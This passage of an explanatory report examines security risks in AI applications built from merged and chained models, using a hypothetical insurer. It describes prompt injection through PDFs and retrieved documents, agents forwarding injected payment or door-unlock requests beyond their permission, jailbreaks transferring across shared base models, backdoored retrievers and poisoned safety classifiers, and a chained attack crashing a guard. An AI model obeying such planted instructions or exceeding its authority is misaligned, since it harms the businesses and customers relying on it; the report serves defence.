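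Dong and colleagues stress that the answers stayed fluent, and the models still gave long answers about as often as before. But some of their results fit that description poorly. ChatGLM's count of grammar errors rose from 3.9 to 13.3, which a reader might well notice. The weakness is more convincing than their claim of stealth because it follows from the arithmetic. A coordinator could multiply each participant's tables and check the product, but these systems usually skip that step to keep the process simple as they grow.

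### Safety lost by accident

Merging can also make a model less safe when no one has planted anything harmful in it. In a 2024 paper subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch", Hammoud and colleagues found that merging one badly aligned model with well-aligned ones can compromise the result (cited in Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, 2026). Here, an aligned model is one trained to refuse harmful requests. Popular model hubs carry many "uncensored" models whose makers have deliberately removed the refusals, so a business could download a bad model without being attacked.

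In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the warning on 120 merged models. They added either a mathematics skill or the task vector of an uncensored model to each of three safety-trained models, varying the merging method and the coefficient. They then sent each merged model 400 harmful requests.

Merging in the uncensored model made Llama and Qwen less safe, as Hammoud and colleagues would have predicted. Harmful responses rose from 17% to as much as 54% on Llama, and from 20% to as much as 61% on Qwen. Both appeared slightly safer with the mathematics skill, mostly because the automatic judges made errors in scoring requests about copyrighted text. Mistral had weaker safety training and gave harmful responses to 48% of requests before any merging. Merging in either model, even the benign mathematics one, raised that to between 51% and 65%.

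The merging method hardly mattered, since all four gave results within 3.5 percentage points of one another. A business can therefore improve safety more by choosing its models carefully than by choosing among the standard merging methods.

These figures come from fixed requests, but a determined user will rephrase a request until the model complies. Ma and colleagues simulated such a user with a program that searches for wording that draws out a harmful response. Merges of Qwen with the mathematics skill, which had given harmful responses to 10–24% of a sample of requests, now gave them to 28–38%. The equivalent Llama merges stayed at 12% or below. With a set of publicly known jailbreaks, the Qwen merges that had looked safe gave harmful responses to 66–76% of requests, compared with 22–24% for Llama. The samples had only 50 requests, so a single figure could be off by more than ten points,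 but Qwen did worse than Llama with every kind of attack the researchers compared.

Merging did not cause most of this weakness. Unmerged Qwen went from 24% to 48% under the same search, so it was at least as easy to break as the merged versions. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, also trace the problem to the base model. They found that one piece of added text could jailbreak many merges of the same base, even though every model in those merges had safety training. They present this as a risk that merging exposes, but unmerged fine-tuned models may well share it. For a business, the practical danger is that an attacker can prepare a jailbreak knowing only which base model the merge used.

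How much harm one bad model does to a merge also depends on the other models. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful data can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too, a problem called emergent misalignment. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) reports that when two models both had this problem, their merge kept 83–96% of the broad misbehaviour at every mixing ratio tested. The two models had learned different narrow behaviours but shared the broad one, which averaging preserved. When only one model had the problem, the broad misbehaviour faded faster than the narrow behaviour it had come with. Merging with an unaffected model therefore helps, but the narrow behaviour may remain after the more obvious signs of trouble have faded.

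A model can also lose its safety training when a developer merges it back towards a base model that never had any. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes such merges for Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper calls the base a "Safety Floor" and argues that these merges create no new risk to the public, because anyone can already download the base. But a business that uses such a merged model could still show its customers toxic answers.

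The same arithmetic can repair a model whose refusals have been weakened by fine-tuning. Merging the model with its earlier version can restore much of its safety and even improve its performance, according to *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025). The two results are compatible because the earlier version in this case still had its safety training. Song and Zheng note that anyone can also subtract the task vector for safety from a model to recover a version without it.

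Merging two models can destroy part of what they learned, even when both had extra safety training. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one small Gemma model to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm and another to refuse jailbreaks. The first graded 77% of requests correctly, and the second refused 88% of jailbreaks. After merging, the model still refused 81–85% of jailbreaks, but it graded at most 12.9% of requests correctly, about half the rate expected from random guessing.

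The two task vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal model's changes were four to five times larger in every layer, which was apparently enough to override the grading ability. Unequal training data explains only part of this. When the researchers cut the refusal model's 262,000 examples to 9,000, to match the grading model, three of the four merging methods still produced models that had lost the grading ability. The fourth produced a model that recovered a little of it, reaching 20%, but refused only 29% of jailbreaks.

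The experiment tested one pair of models with only a billion weights each, and all the main merges used equal coefficients, so other settings might preserve both skills. A test that counted only refusals would have rated the merged models almost as safe as the better of the two originals. If the insurer merged its moderation model into the language model to save computing power, it could lose the moderation in the same way, with no sign of it in the refusal rate.

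## How does an attack spread between models that stay separate?

If the insurer keeps its moderation model separate from its language model, a backdoor in one model's weights can't pass into the other's. But the models in an assembled application still send each other text, scores and search results, and an attack can spread through those. The attacker may be able to start it with a document instead of a model.

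### One hostile claim form

Suppose the insurer also accepts claim forms as PDFs, and a claimant sends one containing an invisible instruction for any software that reads it to treat the claim as already approved. This is prompt injection through a document. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI-controlled robots, distinguishes an attack's entry point from its path and its final effect. Here the attack enters at the form reader and ends in a letter promising money, passing through four models that nobody has tampered with.

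The form reader turns the PDF into plain text, and the insurer assumes that this text matches what an employee would see on the page. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes PDFs where the two differ. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that the original file may contain evidence that a line is untrustworthy, but the model receives only the plain text, without that evidence. Some attacks don't need a hidden instruction. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) found that slightly moving the text boxes on a slide can change the order in which a model reads them, while the slide looks the same to a person. On a claim form, this could lead the model to match an amount with the wrong item.

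The attack can next spread through the search model. Suppose the insurer has extended the search from policy clauses to past claims, so that staff can treat similar cases alike. The hostile form is now in the archive and can turn up in other customers' cases. The embedding model ranks documents by how closely they resemble the question, regardless of whether they can be trusted. Some applications also use a language model to re-sort the results, which gives attackers another opening. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that text planted in a document can make such a model move the document up the list.

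The language model then receives the staff member's request along with the form and the search results. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) gives the rule for such applications, which is that the user and the system define the task, while documents only supply data. But the model reads all of it as one continuous text and depends on its training to tell the task from the data. If it fails, it drafts a letter approving the claim. Liu and colleagues describe the same mistake in a robot that reads a sign correctly but treats the words on it as an order.

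Finally, the moderation model checks the draft for abusive or forbidden content and finds none. This check relies on harmful output looking harmful, and a letter approving a false claim reads just like one approving a genuine claim. To tell them apart, the moderation model would need the original form and the insurer's records, which it doesn't have. The staff member who approves the letter sees a polite draft that has passed its check.

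### Weak components that can direct strong ones

The damage would be greater if the insurer added a model that could pay small claims. The form reader cannot make payments, but its text would reach a model that can. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without a permission tricks a program that has it into using it for them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case similar to the insurer's. A user authorises an AI agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had given it permission only to read. The payment service then makes the payment because the caller's credentials are valid and it can't detect that the request came from an invoice.

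In an experiment in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a malicious search agent had no access to a smart lock, so it sent a request to open the front door to the agent that controlled the lock. A search agent that isn't malicious could start the same attack if it retrieved a document containing the instruction. To assess what a component can do, a business therefore has to count both the component's own permissions and those of every model that acts on its output.

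Language models are easy to misuse in this way because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), whereas in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) every model tested carried out a harmful command when another agent requested it. The second test isolated trust between agents, which may explain some of the difference. Even the lower rate is too high for a business to treat a message as safe just because it came from inside the application.

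### A compromised search model or filter

An attacker who supplies the search model can make an application's answers wrong even when the documents and the language model are sound. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, tested this on an agent that searches repeatedly, choosing each new query based on what it has found. They replaced only the search model, using one with a backdoor. On ordinary questions, the agent's scores stayed within two points of their previous level on a 100-point scale. When a question contained the backdoor's trigger, they fell by 19 to 31 points.

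The trigger could be an everyday word. When the trigger was "author", scores on 90 ordinary questions containing that word were 14 to 35 points lower than with the original search model. Another version of the backdoor promoted one document already in the collection, an article about Pavia Cathedral. For at least 99.8% of triggered questions, the article was among the top three results in every round of searching. A third version kept the agent searching for longer. At its strongest setting, it raised the average time per answer by 80% to 126%.

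If a compromised embedding model gave the claims assistant the wrong policy clause, the language model would quote it accurately, so a reviewer who compared the letter with the clause would find no mistake. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the language model has the backdoor and the search model is uncompromised. The search model fetches private documents, and the language model reveals them when a question contains the trigger. The attacker only has to send questions and needs no access to the documents.

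A compromised filter can be worse than no filter if people rely on it and do fewer checks themselves. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that corrupting 1% of a safety classifier's training examples led it to pass 87% of harmful requests when an attacker added a chosen topic to them. The insurer's staff might read drafts less carefully once the moderation model has cleared them.

### Separate models with the same weakness

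Models check one another best when they fail on different inputs. Suppose the moderation model misses 10% of hostile forms and the language model obeys 10%. If the failures are independent, 1% of hostile forms get past both. If both models fail on the same forms, 10% get past, and the second model adds no protection. A shared cause of failure therefore makes a compromise more likely when the business needs at least one component to resist the attack, although it makes a compromise less likely when any single failure is enough to cause one.

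Models that descend from the same base are likely to share weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks prepared on eight public models against five fine-tuned descendants of each. An attacker could prepare these jailbreaks without sending the descendant any test questions. They worked better on a model when prepared on its own base than on an unrelated one. A standard method succeeded on 9% to 40% of harmful requests, depending on the base, and a method designed to survive fine-tuning succeeded on 63% to 89%.

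Fine-tuning offers some protection against less prepared attackers. According to *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), images that jailbreak a base model often fail once a developer has fully fine-tuned it. But the paper also introduces an attack that transferred much better, and warns that the earlier failures create a false sense of safety.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than it might seem, because many developers train their models on the outputs of the same few leading ones. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much models share weaknesses by counting how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group, then dividing by the number of models. If one attack breaks all eight models in a group, the score is 1/8, and if each model needs its own attack,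 the score is 1.

| Average number of attacks needed to break every model | Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | Eight models from five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| After further training on a Claude model's outputs | 1.7 | 3.8 |

Training on a shared teacher weakened both groups. The larger, more varied group started with the higher score, 0.68 against 0.54, but both groups scored about 0.51 after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. After further training on Claude's outputs, the larger group scored 0.48 and the smaller one 0.29. The larger group's score fell mostly in the first round of training and the smaller group's in the second. Testing each model alone would have missed much of this decline. In a third group, of ten small models, the score for breaking 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models'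 average individual resistance fell by only 5.3%. The counts are upper estimates, since a better search might find attacks that break more models at once.

Models also tend to share mistakes that no attacker caused. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a programming study in which a majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The extreme case is a checker built on the same model as the component it checks. *PlanFlip* (2026) describes a planner and a critic that share a model in this way. If the model accepts a planted instruction when writing a plan, it may accept the instruction again when judging whether the plan is sound.

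### Attacks that fail against the whole application

An attack that works on one model can also fail because another component interferes with it. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven prompt injections meant to push a product into a shopping assistant's top three recommendations. Earlier studies had given the doctored product page directly to the language model, but in these tests the page first had to get through a search model and then a second model that re-sorted the results.

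The search step dropped about a fifth of the doctored pages, because the added text made them less relevant to the shopper's question. The success rate fell most, from about 44% to 15%, for an attack that simply tells the model to ignore its task. Three attacks that used strings of optimised text hardly ever worked, with or without a live search step, so their failure was not due to that step. The most successful attack's rate rose from about 50% to 54% with the search step, because its text repeated the shopper's question and so looked more relevant. The re-sorting model also moved all seven kinds of doctored page up the list, some of them only slightly.

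Three ready-made guard models missed nearly all instances of the two most effective attacks. A guard the researchers trained on examples from only 104 shopping queries caught almost every attack, but when one page in ten was hostile, about 29% of its alarms were false. All the tests used one Qwen model to re-sort the results and write the recommendations, so the findings might differ with other models.

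An attacker can target a chain of models by combining several weaknesses, as *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, March 2026) describes. The paper explains that a jailbreak often depends on exact wording, so a model that rephrases requests can ruin it before it reaches the language model. A guard model may also block the request. Flaws in ordinary software and hardware are limited too, because an intruder confined to one part of a system can see and change little of the rest.

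Their test application had a component that rephrased requests, a guard model from the Llama Guard family and a small Llama 3.2 language model. The guard blocked 63% of the harmful requests that the language model failed to refuse, even though both models came from the Llama family. The researchers combined three attacks to get past these protections. They first used a software flaw to crash the rephrasing component, and requests then skipped it because the application treated it as optional. Next, they used a memory fault to alter the guard's copy of the request but not the language model's, so the guard's verdict, even if reasonable, applied to a different text from the one the language model received. Finally, they used a jailbreak to make the language model answer.

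Banerjee and colleagues report that the combined attack succeeds 57% to 77% of the time, but they calculated that rate rather than measuring it end to end. For one version, they multiplied a 97.3% chance of causing the memory fault by an 82% chance of fooling the guard and an 82% chance of the jailbreak working, which gives 65%. The 97.3% figure comes from other researchers' hardware experiments. The calculation leaves out the chance of crashing the rephrasing component and assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next. If the requests that most easily fooled the guard were also the hardest to jailbreak, the true rate would be lower.

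The attacker also has to know how the application works and run programs on the same physical machine. Few criminals would do all this to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot. More practically, the insurer should know what its application does when the moderation model crashes. If the application sends out drafts unchecked, an attacker who can't fool the model may be able to bypass it by making it crash.

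### A malware detector with three stages

The best evidence on how stages work together comes from antivirus software, which has combined several kinds of detector for years. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (September 2026), Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built a three-stage detector. The first stage compares a file with patterns from known malware. A machine-learning model then classifies the file by its structure, without running it, and another classifies it by its behaviour in a simulated version of Windows. The researchers altered 700 malicious programs to evade detection and tested 37 configurations of the detector against them.

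In the standard configuration, the first stage, pattern matching, alone stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know its patterns, even when the attacker had prepared the programs against an exact copy of the second-stage model. Testing only the second stage would therefore have understated the security of the whole detector. Once the attacker knew the patterns, the first stage stopped only about 25%. An application built from public models is closer to this case, because an attacker can download the same moderation model the insurer uses and practise on it.

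Tests of single stages can also overstate security. Running every apparently harmless file through the simulation took an average of four seconds or more, so the researchers tried configurations in which the second stage could clear a file if its confidence was high enough. These were about ten times faster, but an attacker who fooled the second stage could skip the third, however well the third had performed in its own tests.

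The faster configurations could also save time by training the third stage on fewer files. The fastest to train used only 3,373 behaviour reports for that stage, compared with 67,611 in the standard configuration. It still detected about 96% of ordinary malware with about 1% false alarms, but those figures don't measure its resistance to attack. Under attack, its third stage stopped almost nothing that had got past the first two. The slow standard configuration was the most robust overall.

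Ponte and colleagues did not attack the third stage directly or optimise their programs against the complete detector. An attacker who did so would perform at least as well, so even the standard configuration is probably less secure than it looked. Attacks also slowed the detector, because altered files that got past the early stages went on to the slow simulation.

### When another model helps

Whether an extra check improves security depends first on what it is allowed to do. Suppose three models each miss 20% of hostile forms. The table shows the share of hostile forms that would get through.

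| Rule for accepting a form | Models fail on different forms | Models fail on the same forms |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 20% |
| Any one can approve | 48.8% | 20% |

The figures in the first column are 0.2³ and 1 − 0.8³ because they are for models whose failures are unrelated. A single model would let through 20%. Adding two more would cut that to a twenty-fifth if all three must approve a form, but would more than double it if any one can approve a form alone. The faster malware detectors partly adopted the second rule when they let one stage clear a file. Requiring all three to approve would also block more honest forms, since three checks that each wrongly reject 1% would together reject up to 3%.

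A second moderation model would help the insurer most if it came from an unrelated base model, compared the draft letter with the original form, and could only hold a letter back for a person to review. Downloading it would still add another file that could be malicious, so it should run without access to payments or customer records.

A model that adds a new ability is harder to justify on security grounds. If the insurer put a summariser between the form reader and a payment model, the summariser would be another model that could pass on a hostile form's instruction. The payment model would then receive that instruction in a trusted model's summary instead of a stranger's form. The summariser might happen to drop the instruction, as the search step dropped a fifth of the doctored shopping pages, but an attacker can write the next form so that the instruction looks like something a summary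 should keep.

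## Why is it hard to find out where each component came from?

A second moderation model helps the insurer most if it descends from a different base model than the first, so the insurer needs to know what both descend from. It also needs to know its language model's origins to judge which publishers that model depends on and whether a newly announced flaw affects it. Public records often lack this information because publishers leave much of it out. Merging also discards information that nobody can recover from the weights.

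### What publishers leave out

Hugging Face lets a publisher name the model they started from, but the field is optional and the hub doesn't check the answer, as Bin Adil and Aamir explain in *modelDNA* (2026). Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the records of all 1,922,385 models on the hub in August 2025 for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Publishers had named a base model for 29.6% of them and a training dataset for only 7.1%. The researchers could identify only 10,193 of the 12,514 dataset names they looked up, which came from models with at least one like and from those models' ancestors.

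According to *TensorDex* (2026), 74.2% of the hub's 2,751,212 repositories lacked lineage information in March 2026. Popular models had better records, but 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth still lacked this information. Some of these repositories have no lineage to report, because a model trained from scratch has no parent model.

Publishers also fill in the field wrongly. Many copy the details from someone else's repository or edit them by hand in ways that misstate the model's lineage. A few hide a parent model. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

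Documentation also gets poorer from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that the model card of a derived model is, on average, about half as long as its parent's. The wording of about 30% of derived models' cards suggests that a program wrote them. A business that picks a specialised model from the bottom of a family tree therefore tends to get the poorest documentation.

In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face (producers) and 95 who use such models in their software (consumers) what makes it hard to trace a model's lineage.

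| Obstacle | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| The information is scattered across several sites | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| The creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping changes are hard to separate | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| Derived models have no clear link to their parents | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| Lineage information has no standard format | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| Inconsistent names make models hard to follow | 26.0% | 23.2% |

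Only 27.9% of the producers and 31.4% of the consumers had traced a model further back than its immediate parent. The true figures may well be lower, because only about 6% of the people invited took part, and those who did probably care more about documentation than most.

Time pressure seems to explain more of the gaps in documentation than secrecy does. About 64% of producers said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while about 10% said that confidential details about the base model did. Consumers don't seem very worried about hidden upstream models, which only 6.3% put among their three main concerns. To verify a base model, 40% relied on the hub's own records and 14.7% inspected the weights or did some other manual audit.

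### Half-empty bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in an AI system. It is meant to let a business search for an affected component in seconds instead of reading model cards one by one. A program can generate the list, but only from information the publisher has provided.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used OWASP's generator to produce AI bills of materials for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator's completeness scores averaged 54.31 out of 100, and none was above 68.7.

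Even the score of 54 is inflated, because every list earned 20 points for four basic fields, such as a serial number and the format version. The part describing the model itself is worth 30 points, and the average list earned about six.

| Information | Share of lists that had it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
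| Research paper | 13.50% |
| A description beyond placeholder text | 0.22% |

Some fields may be empty because the generator missed information that publishers provided. None of the 97,940 lists had an entry for intended use, although publishers often describe it in their model cards, so the generator probably misses it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

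The researchers could not count parent models in their field-by-field tally, and for tracing a flaw, that information matters more than the fields they did count. A supplier could give the insurer a valid list with an above-average score, and the insurer would still not know which models the supplier's model came from.

### Lineage becomes a network

A fine-tuned model has one parent, so repeated fine-tuning produces a family tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a method for rebuilding such trees. The method assumes every model has exactly one parent and no intermediate model is missing. Merged models violate the first assumption because they have several parents, and deleted models violate the second. Any of a merged model's parents may also be a merge, so lines of descent can split and rejoin, forming a network instead of a tree.

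A model can be several steps removed from the root model it was derived from. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 96% of image models are one step from their root, compared with 55% of language models. More than 5% of language models are at least five steps away.

A complete record is very unlikely for a model with several generations of merges behind it. Suppose the insurer wants to trace a model back three generations. If the model came from three rounds of fine-tuning, three publishers must each have named a parent. If the model, its parents and its grandparents are each a merge of two models, seven publishers must have named the parents: one for the model, two for its parents and four for its grandparents. The table assumes that each publisher decides independently.

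| Chance that each publisher names the parents | Three rounds of fine-tuning | Three generations of two-way merges |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 73% | 48% |

Careful publishers probably build on one another's work, so the real chances are likely somewhat better. But even if nine in ten publishers kept good records, more than half of such merges would have a gap in their records.

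A gap in a merged model's record is also easier to overlook than one in a fine-tuned model's. When a fine-tuned model's record breaks off, the reader notices. But if a merged model has three parents and its publisher names only two, the reader can trace both back to well-known developers and see no sign that a third exists. The missing parent's own ancestors are hidden too.

In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much information about models' origins is missing. More than half of the 317,133 language models they studied lacked a licence or a statement of how the publisher had derived the model. They trained software to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags. With the predictions filled in, the number of chains they could follow from one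 derivation to the next rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and many merges that had looked self-contained appeared as steps in longer chains. Because the added entries are predictions, they show roughly how much is missing but can't establish where any particular model came from.

Even an entry that labels a model as a merge can be ambiguous. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) gives Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as an example of a merge with several predecessors, including an image model from Google and a language model from Alibaba. Nobody can average the weights of two such different networks, so the label presumably covers models joined end to end as well as models whose weights were added together. These two kinds of merge carry different risks.

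### Why nobody can calculate the parents

If the records are missing, the merged weights alone are not enough to identify the original models. In the opening example, averaging fine-tuned models A and B gave a merged model with the weights (1.2, 1.5), but averaging many other pairs would give the same result.

| First parent | Second parent | Average |
|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 2.0) | (1.0, 1.0) | (1.2, 1.5) |
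| (1.2, 1.5) | (1.2, 1.5) | (1.2, 1.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | (1.2, 1.5) |

The first row shows the true parents. The second shows two copies of the same model, which average to that model. Any model could be the first parent, because there is always a second that brings the average back to (1.2, 1.5). Recovering the parents means finding four numbers from only two. Likewise, merging two real models with seven billion weights each leaves seven billion numbers from which to recover fourteen billion. The merging coefficients are usually unknown as well.

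The problem can be solved if someone already suspects the right models. Suppose the insurer has the base model (1.0, 2.0) and both fine-tuned models. It can then calculate the amounts of the two task vectors in the merge, a and b. The first weight gives 1.0 + 0.4a = 1.2, so a is 0.5, and the second gives 2.0 − b = 1.5, so b is also 0.5. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions of real merges in a similar way. They calculated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 for Monarch-7B, whose maker had published the proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

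Estimates of how much each candidate model contributed to a merged model can be misleading if the list of candidates is incomplete. For example, AlphaMonarch-7B descends directly from Monarch-7B. When Monarch-7B was on the list, the calculation correctly gave it the entire share. When the list contained AlphaMonarch-7B's grandparents but not Monarch-7B, the calculation spread the weight over older ancestors and gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. The tool did not classify the result as a merge, but someone who looked only at the shares could mistake them for the proportions in which the models were merged. Models that their owners have deleted or never published can't be included in the list.

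### Names and files that change

Software usually requests a model from Hugging Face by the publisher's account name and the model's title. If the publisher deletes the account, anyone can register its name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) explains how this lets a stranger replace a model without breaking into anything.

The danger is greatest after a company moves its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so existing software keeps working and its developers have no reason to change anything. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same title, the redirect stops and the software downloads the stranger's model. If the company had deleted its models without moving them, the software would have failed before the stranger took the name, which might have prompted someone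 to investigate.

Saraf and Balassiano of the security company Palo Alto Networks tested this on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one such account for each service and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed the models through the cloud services, they gained access to the environments that ran them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names a stranger could claim. Google has scanned for orphaned models daily since they reported the problem in February 2025, but the researchers say the risk remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

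When a model's name starts to refer to a different model, this affects records as well as software. A bill of materials that lists a model by name can be accurate when it is written but refer to a different model a year later, even if nobody has edited it.

Hashes can help identify exact copies of a model that have been given new names. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one digit of a file produces a different one. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users took models that another hub, Civitai, had banned and reuploaded them under titles such as "Test model", which conceal what the models do. Civitai had a hash for each model it deleted, so exact copies could still be identified.

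A hash doesn't help trace a model once someone converts the file, which people often do. Converting a Llama-type model to GGUF reorders some of its weights, and most people also round the weights to save space. Rounding might shrink a model with seven billion weights from about 15 GB to 4.4 GB. The converted model behaves almost as before, and any backdoor may well survive, but the hash no longer matches the original's. Folding in an adapter or merging models also changes the hash, so the hash of the insurer's language model would match nothing on any hub. Only a statistical comparison of the weights might still reveal a relationship to another model.

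Owners sometimes remove models that people have already used, for legal or commercial reasons, and each removal leaves a gap in the lineage of the models derived from them. Hosted models can disappear quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that researchers checked a hosting service on 17 August 2026 for fifteen models they had named in a study and found that ten were gone. The study had taken its measurements between 30 May and 11 June. By August it was too late to test those ten models for a particular flaw.

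### Adapters for a different version

An adapter stores changes to the weights of one particular version of a base model. If a weight is 1.0 in that version and the adapter adds 0.4, the result is 1.4, as the adapter's maker intended. If the weight is 1.3 in another version, the same adapter produces 1.7, creating a model that nobody has trained or tested. The software loads the adapter without an error when both versions have weight tables of the same shape.

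*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon) reports such silent mismatches among public adapters. It proposes checking, before merging, whether the adapter's base matches the model it will be merged into and whether the adapter changes the weights by more than a negligible amount. Two of the four adapters considered for a Mistral model failed these checks. Four adapters are far too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole hub, but including faulty adapters raised the measured damage to the model's other skills by about ten percentage points.

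A wrongly stated base model can be easier to catch than other mistakes. When Liu and colleagues collected their 958 adapters for Llama, they discarded a few whose weight matrices did not fit the base model the publisher had stated. They also left out every adapter without licence information.

A wrong version label can cause a business to miss a warning. If a developer announces a flaw in version 0.2 of a model, an insurer whose adapter was built for that version but labeled 0.3 would conclude that it isn't affected. A version mismatch also doesn't reliably disable an attack, since RogueMerge's backdoor usually still worked despite a similar mismatch.

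### Licence terms lost along the way

Licences can fill some gaps in a model's lineage, because many require people to pass on the original author's name. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, but anyone who redistributes the work must include the licence text and copyright notice. If everyone did so, a business could learn who had contributed to a model by reading the notices in its folder.

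Few publishers include both the full licence text and a copyright notice with their models. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences and found the full licence text in 4.2% of them. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Large organisations did no better, with both present in seven of 462 models and datasets from fifteen prominent publishers. One popular embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which does the same job as the insurer's embedding model, lacked the licence text although 907 applications in the audit used it.

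Even when a model came with complete documents, only 5.75% of the applications that used it reproduced its copyright notice. Counting all the others as breaches would probably overstate the total. Jewitt and colleagues identified applications by code that loads a model, and many of those programs may download the model from the hub when they start. A developer who distributes only the model's name may have no duty to include its notice. The researchers stress that they are not lawyers, and they don't rule on individual cases.

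Licence terms can also change between a model and those derived from it. In their study of missing metadata, Ajibode and colleagues found that 34.8% of the distinct sequences of licences contained an incompatible step, most often from a licence that forbids commercial use to one that allows it. They counted each sequence once, however many models shared it, so the share of models that break their licences may be different. The insurer could download a model whose label permits business use, merge it, and later learn that a grandparent model's licence forbids it. The insurer might then have to rebuild its language model.

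### Suppliers that don't name their models

If the insurer replaced its form reader with an online service, it would no longer have that component's files to examine. It would send a scan to the supplier and get text back. The service might run one model or five, and the supplier could change them overnight. The insurer's own list of components would show only the service's name.

The supplier may not know where every component came from. Saraf and Balassiano point out that someone who picks a model from a cloud company's catalogue may be using one from Hugging Face without ever dealing with Hugging Face. They also found models with abandoned account names on Kaggle, Google's data science site. A supplier that builds on such a catalogue passes this uncertainty on to its customers.

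Some suppliers know where their components came from but prefer not to say. When asked how their team finds out which applications a flawed model affects, one respondent to the survey by Ajibode and colleagues answered, "Not willing to reveal trade secrets, sorry." Suppliers have a fair reason for secrecy, since the choice of models may be much of what they sell, and it also keeps attackers from getting a copy to practise on. But customers then depend on the supplier to tell them whether an announced flaw affects their application, and a supplier with a reputation to protect may not hurry to do so.

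### Tracing the insurer's language model

The insurer merged the claims assistant's language model in-house, so it can easily identify the immediate source models if the engineer recorded the files and coefficients. Without that record, the insurer can't trace the model's origins at all, because no one can identify the source models from the merged weights.

Suppose the note exists. The details below are hypothetical, but each gap in them is common.

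| Component | What the public record contains | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer's name, a technical report and a licence | The developer describes the training data only in general terms |
| First fine-tuned model, for insurance | The name of the base model | The publisher names no dataset and doesn't mention any steps in between |
| Second fine-tuned model, for summarising | A statement that it is a merge, with two parents | One parent leads back to the base, and the owner of the other has deleted it |
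| Adapter, for the tone of a letter | The family of the base model | The publisher gives no version and no training data |

The entries for all three added models list the base model or its family, which most entries on the hub do not. The insurer could not have chosen them for a merge without knowing that they shared a base. But the entry for the first fine-tuned model does not show whether it was made directly from that base. A publisher who starts from someone else's fine-tuned model can truthfully say that the result is based on Llama without mentioning the intermediate model or who made it.

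Training data is the least complete part of the record. If the three additions are typical of models with more than 100 downloads, about one of them will have a dataset listed. So if an attacker planted a backdoor by doctoring training examples, the insurer probably couldn't identify the dataset that contained them.

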